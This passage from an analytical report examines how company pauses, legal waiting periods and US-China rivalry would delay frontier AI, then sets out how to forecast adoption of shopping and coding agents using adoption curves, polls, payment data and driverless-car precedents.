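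Staff can also influence AI companies quietly through their choice of employer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people do this. This influence may weaken if AI takes over more of the research, because a company that needs fewer people can more easily ignore those who object.

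### What a six-week delay at one company achieves

In that essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and security, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Public reluctance was not his stated reason, but the delay helps show what protesters or regulators would achieve by causing a pause of that length.

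A six-week delay would achieve very little, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The AI Futures Project estimates from its model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The main reason is that research continues during the wait. Anthropic's staff can keep experimenting and improving their methods with the models they already have, then use what they learn when training starts in January. They mainly lose the new model's help with later research. For example, if that model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would set research back by about two and a half days.

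Amodei also committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. He proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of such waits.

| Measure | Milestone | Median or modelled delay | Estimate by |
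|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after each model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
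| 60–90-day wait after each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait after each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Repeated waits have more effect than a single delay because each wait postpones a model's help in building the next one. The estimates agree fairly well, but they all come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm one another. They also assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout the acceleration, when the temptation to break it would be greatest. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude lead to a dangerous system, as he supposes, the waits add up to only 84 days.

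*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead while hardly changing the date when someone builds a dangerous system. A company that holds back alone mostly changes which company builds one first.

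The company can still do some good by making its own model safer or by persuading others to follow. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails. Supporting guardrails is much easier for a company than delaying its own training, so this is only weak evidence that others are following Anthropic's example.

### Rivalry between countries

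Attitudes to AI differ widely between countries. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* describes an Ipsos survey in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese respondents were more urban and educated than the population as a whole, so the true gap may be smaller.

Amodei estimates that American companies' models are no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models in most cases. If an American law stopped development for a year and Chinese laboratories continued at full speed, the lead would disappear. The loss would be smaller if those laboratories depend on copying American methods and models, because they would have less to copy.

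Amodei concludes that pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He supports a slower pace at home, cooperation with China on safety, and continued controls on chip exports. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead allows. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown in both countries. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety research will take and whether a pause would make China more willing to negotiate.

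American voters seem less concerned about the AI race with China than their president is. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, while fewer than half said the same about competing with China. An American leader who wanted an agreement would therefore have some public support.

Consumers' attitudes matter more to this rivalry if a country's advantage comes from using AI widely. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained most from past general-purpose technologies by spreading them throughout their economies, even when others made the key inventions. If AI follows that pattern, Americans who refuse to use it could set their country back more than a few months' delay in a laboratory would.

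Regulators have often ended dangerous competition between companies within one country. Narayanan and Kapoor cite steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where rules forced companies to bear the cost of poor safety. No regulator has that power over both the US and Chinese governments. Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis also leaves out military AI, where rivalry may be strongest.

### How long the delays would need to be

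Forecasts of advanced AI differ widely in how much time they leave for public reluctance to slow its development. The AI Futures Project's median date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work is July 2027, according to ronbodkin. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Jurkovic expects superintelligence in early 2028 if nobody slows development, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it by 2030. A ban that takes a year to pass would come too late for the July 2027 date and might just be in time to affect the early 2028 one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades, which would leave time for laws, professional rules and even generational change.

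Amodei has suggested that an extra year or two for safety research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By the calculation above, public reluctance would have to cut computing power by 64% to gain one year and by 87% to gain two. Neither consumers nor opponents of data centres have come close to causing cuts that large.

| Source of the delay | Likely delay to the strongest models | Effect on the American lead over China |
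|---|---|---|
| Consumers refuse agents | Under 3 months, unless computing power falls by more than a fifth | Small loss |
| Towns refuse data centres | About 3 months if a fifth of capacity is lost | Small loss |
| One company stops training for six weeks | 2–3 days | Almost none |
| An American ban that covers laboratory research | Up to the length of the ban | Loss of up to the full length |
| The same ban in both countries | Up to the length of the ban | None if both comply |

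These estimates are rough, and those for the bans assume that governments can enforce them. Of the five, only the bans could delay development by the year or two that Amodei mentions, and only a ban in both countries would do so without the United States losing its lead.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI's main effects come from wide use, it matters much more when consumers and employers refuse to use it, because they delay those effects directly. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests of AI-written research as models improve. If expert reviewers begin to accept AI-written papers, that will be more reason to think laboratories can keep advancing whether or not the public uses their products.

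## How to forecast AI agent deployment with reluctance included

A forecast of AI agent deployment needs estimates of both how fast developers can supply working agents and how many people will refuse them. Forecasters of driverless cars were wrong mostly about supply. Including reluctance doesn't improve a forecast much if the forecast puts the arrival of a working product years too early.

### The record of driverless-car forecasts

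Companies' predictions about self-driving cars for 2020 failed because the cars could not yet drive safely on their own. In April 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. In 2026 Tesla had 25 cars operating without a human supervisor, according to FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026). Waymo announced in 2018 that it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day, but its fleet in November 2026 was 4,488 cars. Business Insider's research arm predicted ten million self-driving cars by 2020, but it counted partially automated cars, so the forecast was less wrong than its headline suggested. Public reluctance could not have affected these outcomes, because hardly anyone could buy a driverless ride in 2020.

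The public was also too optimistic. *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* collected answers from 18,970 people in 128 countries between 2014 and 2019, and the median answer was 2030. In some of the surveys, 15–22% expected it by 2020, but that share shrank as the date approached. In 2019, 55% of American drivers told AAA that most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029 (Infrastructure USA, 2019). They will almost certainly be wrong, because Americans own roughly 290 million vehicles and buy only about 16 million new ones a year. Even if every car sold from 2027 to 2029 were driverless, only about one in six on the road would be.

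The 55% also depends on AAA's wording, since some drivers may think a car with driver assistance has the "ability" to drive itself. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, only 9% of Americans said most vehicles on the road would be autonomous in under ten years.

Waymo's target for 2026 was more realistic but still looks too high. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) described the company as on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reported that its co-chief executive repeated the target in February. In November Waymo was still reporting just over half a million. FutureSearch expects about 650,000 when Alphabet next reports results, and puts the chance of a million at about 1 in 14. Outsiders had expected even more in early 2025, when forecasters on Manifold's play-money prediction market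 *How many paid Waymo rides per week at the end of 2026?* gave a 57% chance to two million or more and only 14% to fewer than a million.

Arithmetic would have cast doubt on the target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026. At about 20 rides per car per day, that takes roughly 7,200 cars. Waymo had just over 3,000 in December 2025 and was adding 265 to 300 a month, so even at the higher rate it would have ended 2026 with about 6,600.

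Safety problems then slowed Waymo further. It suspended freeway rides from May into July, and its California trips fell from 47,205 a day in April to 44,964 in June. Weaker demand could have contributed to that fall, but rides per car stayed high nationally. FutureSearch cut its median forecast from 770,000 to 650,000 over 12 days in November, after California's freeway ban, new recalls and a storm. The ban was a response to safety failures, so it is not evidence of reluctance either.

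Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. In May, FutureSearch expected the first paid ride in Waymo's new car, the Ojai, around 1 October. It took place on 29 July in Phoenix, because Arizona requires no separate permission to charge fares. California approved the car two weeks later. A forecast of first use should therefore be based on the most permissive place, while a forecast of national use also has to account for stricter ones.

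### Which precedent fits which agent

| Technology | Cost of a first trial | Visibility of harm | Reversibility | Veto points | Who decides | Pressure from competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | $12,000–25,000 a cycle | High | None after a birth | Few | Couples | Low |
| Huntington's test | Free in Britain | Low | None | Few | People at risk | None |
| Embryo selection for intelligence | Up to $50,000, plus IVF | Low | None after a birth | Few in the US | Parents | Low so far |
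| Robotaxis | About $20 | High | High, unless someone is hurt | Many | Passengers, states and cities | Low |
| GM crops | One season's seed | Low | Partial | Many in Europe | Farmers, shops and governments | High among farmers |
| Shopping agents | Free | Medium | High with a refund | Few in law, many among shops | Shoppers | Low |
| Coding agents in firms | A subscription | Medium | High with tests and backups | One or two per firm | Managers | High |
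| Agents that decide on loans or parole | A long project | Low | Low | Many | Institutions | High for lenders, none for parole boards |

A cheap first trial lets people test their fears. They can take a $20 robotaxi ride or open a free Muse account, and a farmer can try GM seed on one field. A firm can cancel a coding agent's subscription, but a bank that wants an agent to approve loans has to connect it to customer records and check its decisions for months. IVF and embryo selection cost thousands, and parents can't undo the choice of an embryo. Even a free trial attracts few people if they can't undo the result, as with the Huntington's test.

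Visible harm can lead to sudden restrictions, as happened after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. An early IVF baby with a birth defect would have had a similar effect. A shopper will probably notice a wrong delivery, but not that her agent overpaid by $10. Programmers catch many of a coding agent's errors in tests but miss others until a customer complains. Harm is harder to see when an agent wrongly refuses a loan, because the applicant may never learn the reason. Any harm from the Huntington's test, embryo selection or GM food is also hard for the public to see. Some harm can't be undone, such as the months a prisoner loses when wrongly denied parole.

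No law stops an American from letting an agent shop, but each shop can refuse to deal with it, as Amazon does. Forter screens online orders for fraud, and its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that 80% of agent orders in late November went through shops' ordinary web pages, where a shop can block an agent as it would any other unwanted bot. Robotaxis need the consent of states and sometimes cities, and GM crops needed the consent of European governments and supermarkets. Courts, legislators and regulators could all stop agents that decide on parole or loans. In the United States, IVF, embryo selection and the Huntington's test mostly need only a willing clinic.

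Competition matters most to businesses. A farmer is under pressure to plant GM seed if it gives the neighbours cheaper harvests, as is a software firm to use AI agents if its rivals deliver faster with them. A lender that decides in minutes can take customers from one that needs a week, but a parole board has no competitors. Shoppers and robotaxi passengers lose little by waiting to adopt. Parents may feel more pressure to select embryos if other families do, but too few have done it for this to have happened yet.

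Shopping agents most resemble robotaxis, which grew quickly while only a minority of people were willing to ride in them. GM seed on American farms is the best precedent for coding agents, because businesses chose it for profit and it covered most of the land planted with maize and soya. Agents that decide on loans or parole are closer to GM food in Europe, because the people affected see little benefit and many institutions can refuse on their behalf.

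### A forecast for purchases without approval

The outcome in this example is the share of US adults who, during 2029, let an AI agent choose and pay for at least one item without approving the purchase. Subscriptions, reorders of a product the shopper chose earlier, and purchases confirmed in a chat do not count. The share should be measured from payment records. A forecaster who relied on surveys might conclude that almost a tenth of adults already use agents this way, because 6–10% of respondents say an agent has bought something for them.

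Payment records show far less use. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments it recorded over the same period a year earlier (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts agents' share at one order in 6,150. At the average of $218 that Forter reports for an agent order, Stripe's total comes to about 92,000 orders. Even if a different American placed each one, the buyers would be about 0.03% of US adults. The true share is somewhat higher because Stripe doesn't process every agent's purchases.

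The forecast starts on 1 January 2027. Muse placed about half of the agent orders on Forter's network in late November. When Muse pays through Link, Stripe's wallet, the user approves each purchase in the chat (FinWave Japan, *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応*, 2026). Many agent purchases so far therefore don't count. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a wallet in November that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets.

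The agents still make many mistakes. Wahba describes a test in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, and only 57% of the trips produced a suitable purchase or suggestion. Slow growth in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence of reluctance.

The low ceiling is 11%, the share of Americans who told Gartner they would let AI make purchase decisions about household supplies. The middle ceiling is 25%, based on the 23% of adults who trust AI to handle transactions for them, according to Wahba, and the 24% who told Ipsos they would let it choose the best product. The high ceiling is 50%, roughly the share in another Ipsos poll who would let an agent buy at least some things without asking. Croud's 69% is too high for this outcome because it includes reorders.

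Actual orders suggest that people may loosen their spending limits. Nearly half of the Ipsos respondents who set conditions wanted a limit below $50, but about 74% of agent orders on Forter's network cost $50 or more. However, early users are probably bolder than most people, and many of them approved their orders.

The table uses the Bass formula with its average values, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. For the rising ceilings, the calculation runs in small steps and raises the ceiling at each one.

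| Ceiling | Share of adults at the end of 2029 | Years until 10% of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 11% | 1.7% | 12.0 |
| 11%, rising 2 points a year | 2.1% | 7.1 |
| 11%, rising 5 points a year | 2.6% | 5.8 |
| Fixed at 25% | 3.8% | 5.6 |
| Fixed at 50% | 7.5% | 3.6 |
| Nobody refuses | 15% | 2.3 |

If the ceiling is fixed at 11% of adults, reaching 10% means reaching 91% of eventual users. The formula gives ln[(1 + 12.67 × 0.909)/(1 − 0.909)]/0.41, or about 12 years, which puts the date in early 2039. If the ceiling instead rises by two percentage points a year, the date comes almost five years earlier. The same rise adds 0.4 points to the 2029 forecast, so the assumption about the ceiling matters much more for long forecasts than for short ones.

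Young people replacing older ones would raise the ceiling by only about a third of a point a year. The number of Americans who turn 18 each year equals about 1.5% of the adult population. The estimate assumes that 27% of them would delegate a purchase, as in Generation Z, compared with 4% of the older people they replace. For the ceiling to rise by two points or more a year, people would have to change their minds.

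Shopping agents may spread faster or slower than average. Generative AI reached about 40% of US adults within 21 months of ChatGPT's release. With average values of p and q, reaching that level would take 5.6 years even if nobody refused, so generative AI spread about three times as fast. Shopping agents may not match that speed because, unlike chatbots answering questions, they put users' money at risk. They could even spread more slowly than average if they choose badly or large shops block them. The next table shows the share of adults using shopping agents at the end of 2029 with p and q at half, equal to and double the average. The percentages in brackets are judgements of how likely each assumption is.

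| Ceiling | Half speed (25%) | Average speed (50%) | Double speed (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (40%) | 0.6% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| 25% (40%) | 1.5% | 3.8% | 11% |
| 50% (20%) | 2.9% | 7.5% | 22% |

**Restrictions and incidents.** Suppose a law or nationwide banking rule has a 5% chance of requiring approval for every purchase, which would reduce the outcome to zero. Congress has moved slowly on driverless cars, so a federal law on agents by 2029 seems unlikely. Suppose also that a serious incident, such as a wave of thefts through hijacked agents, has a 20% chance of occurring and would halve the number of users. Orders from California's regulator led to two national halts in robotaxi service in about six years, but the second affected only freeways. Together, these two risks lower the average forecast by 15% (5% plus half of 20%).

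Combining every ceiling, speed and event gives a median of about 2.5% of adults, or nearly 7 million people. The 10th to 90th percentile range is 0.6% to 11%, and the chance of reaching 10% is about one in eight. The true range is probably wider, because the calculation treats ceiling and speed as independent, when both will rise if people like the agents.

The forecaster can isolate the effect of refusal by comparing ceilings at the same speed. At average speed, 10% use comes 3.3 years later under the middle ceiling than if nobody refused, and 9.7 years later under the low ceiling. Both figures are upper limits on the effect of reluctance, because many people refuse agents that make mistakes and would accept better ones.

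### Coding agents inside firms

Polls of shoppers are a poor guide to the adoption of coding agents, because managers buy the agents. Suppose ten firms employ 100 programmers each, and a quarter of the programmers at each firm would choose to use an agent. If the programmers decide for themselves, 250 will use one. If six of the managers require agents and the other four leave the choice to their staff, 700 will. If all ten managers forbid agents, no one will.

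Forecasters should weight each firm by the number of programmers it employs, and survey managers and security teams instead of the public. Use can rise quickly in one budget year, but it can also fall quickly because one serious breach could lead many security teams to ban the same agent in the same week.

An average forecast for coding and shopping agents would be accurate for neither, because use of coding agents is already far ahead. Most computing and publishing firms use AI, and experienced users of Claude Code often switch on automatic approval. By the end of 2029, more than half of American programmers will probably work in firms that let an agent change code without approval of each step. The median forecast for shopping agents is that only about 2.5% of adults will let one make purchases without their approval by then.

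Programmers' reluctance could still reduce the benefit. They may check every line because they distrust the agent, or accept its work without reading it because their manager wants more output. Purchase records would look the same in both cases, so a productivity forecast also needs data on how long programmers spend reviewing code.

### Common errors and their symptoms

Forecasters can easily mistake interest in AI for delegation to it. Adobe found that AI-generated visits to American shopping sites rose 91% in a year, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Salesforce had projected that AI would drive $75.8 billion of the $357 billion in worldwide spending during Black Friday week. Both figures include people who ask a chatbot for advice and then buy the product themselves.

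| Error | Symptom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting interest as delegation | The evidence consists of visits, accounts or general AI use | Visits rose 91%, but agents placed one order in 6,150 |
| Extending early growth | The curve soon passes the whole population | Agent orders grew 16-fold in three months; three more such periods would take use from 0.03% to over 100% of adults |
| Treating a target as a forecast | Nobody has checked what supplies it needs | A million Waymo rides a week needed about 7,200 cars |
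| Fixing the ceiling at today's poll | The ceiling is the same in 2027 and 2037 | An 11% ceiling delays 10% use until 2039 |
| Counting one refusal twice | The same poll justifies both a low ceiling and slow growth | The 2029 forecast falls from 1.7% to 0.6% |
| Blaming reluctance for a bad product | There is no test of how well the product works | Agents failed on 43% of Visa's shopping trips |
| Choosing only famous precedents | All of them ended the same way | IVF and robotaxis, without GM food |

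### What should move the forecast

The number of users at the end of 2027 will be the first good test of the forecast. If about 0.4% of adults (one million people) have let an agent buy without approval, the closest matches are the low ceiling at average speed and the middle ceiling at half speed. Both lead to about 1.6% in 2029, so the forecast should fall. If the share is about 2%, the closest matches are the high ceiling at average speed, which leads to 7.5% in 2029, and the middle ceiling at double speed, which leads to 11%. The median should then at least triple. The number of users would not show whether the ceiling or the speed was responsible in either case.

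Some people in the industry expect much faster growth. Ndidi Oteh, who runs Accenture's marketing business, said agents could make 10% of American holiday purchases in 2027 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). Reaching that share from one order in 6,150 would require 615-fold growth in a year. Agent orders on Forter's network did grow 197-fold from the 2025 peak season, but from almost nothing. Oteh's figure also appears to include purchases that shoppers approve, so even if she is right, a forecaster would need to know how many purchases agents made without approval.

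Repeat purchases are more informative than first ones. One in three people who shopped through an agent on Black Friday had never done so before (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday*). Stripe's head of economic research says customers seem to be coming back. If most of the newcomers buy again by spring and start letting agents buy without their approval, the ceiling should rise. If they return only for discounts, it should stay where it is.

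Better agents would provide the clearest evidence about reluctance. If agents succeeded on 95% of trips in a repeat of Visa's test, shops let them in and banks covered losses, most practical reasons for refusing would be gone. If use then stayed near 1% for two years, that would justify a ceiling close to 11%. A sharp rise would show that much of the earlier refusal was caution. At present, customers may have to bear the losses themselves. Landymore links to a November report that more banks are telling customers who use agents that they are on their own, even if someone hacks the agent.

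A serious incident should lower the forecast at once, but the recovery matters more than the first drop. If users return within three months of a widely reported theft, the assumption that an incident halves their number is too pessimistic. If regulators respond by requiring approval of each purchase, the outcome would be zero even if agent shopping recovered completely, because the purchases would no longer qualify.
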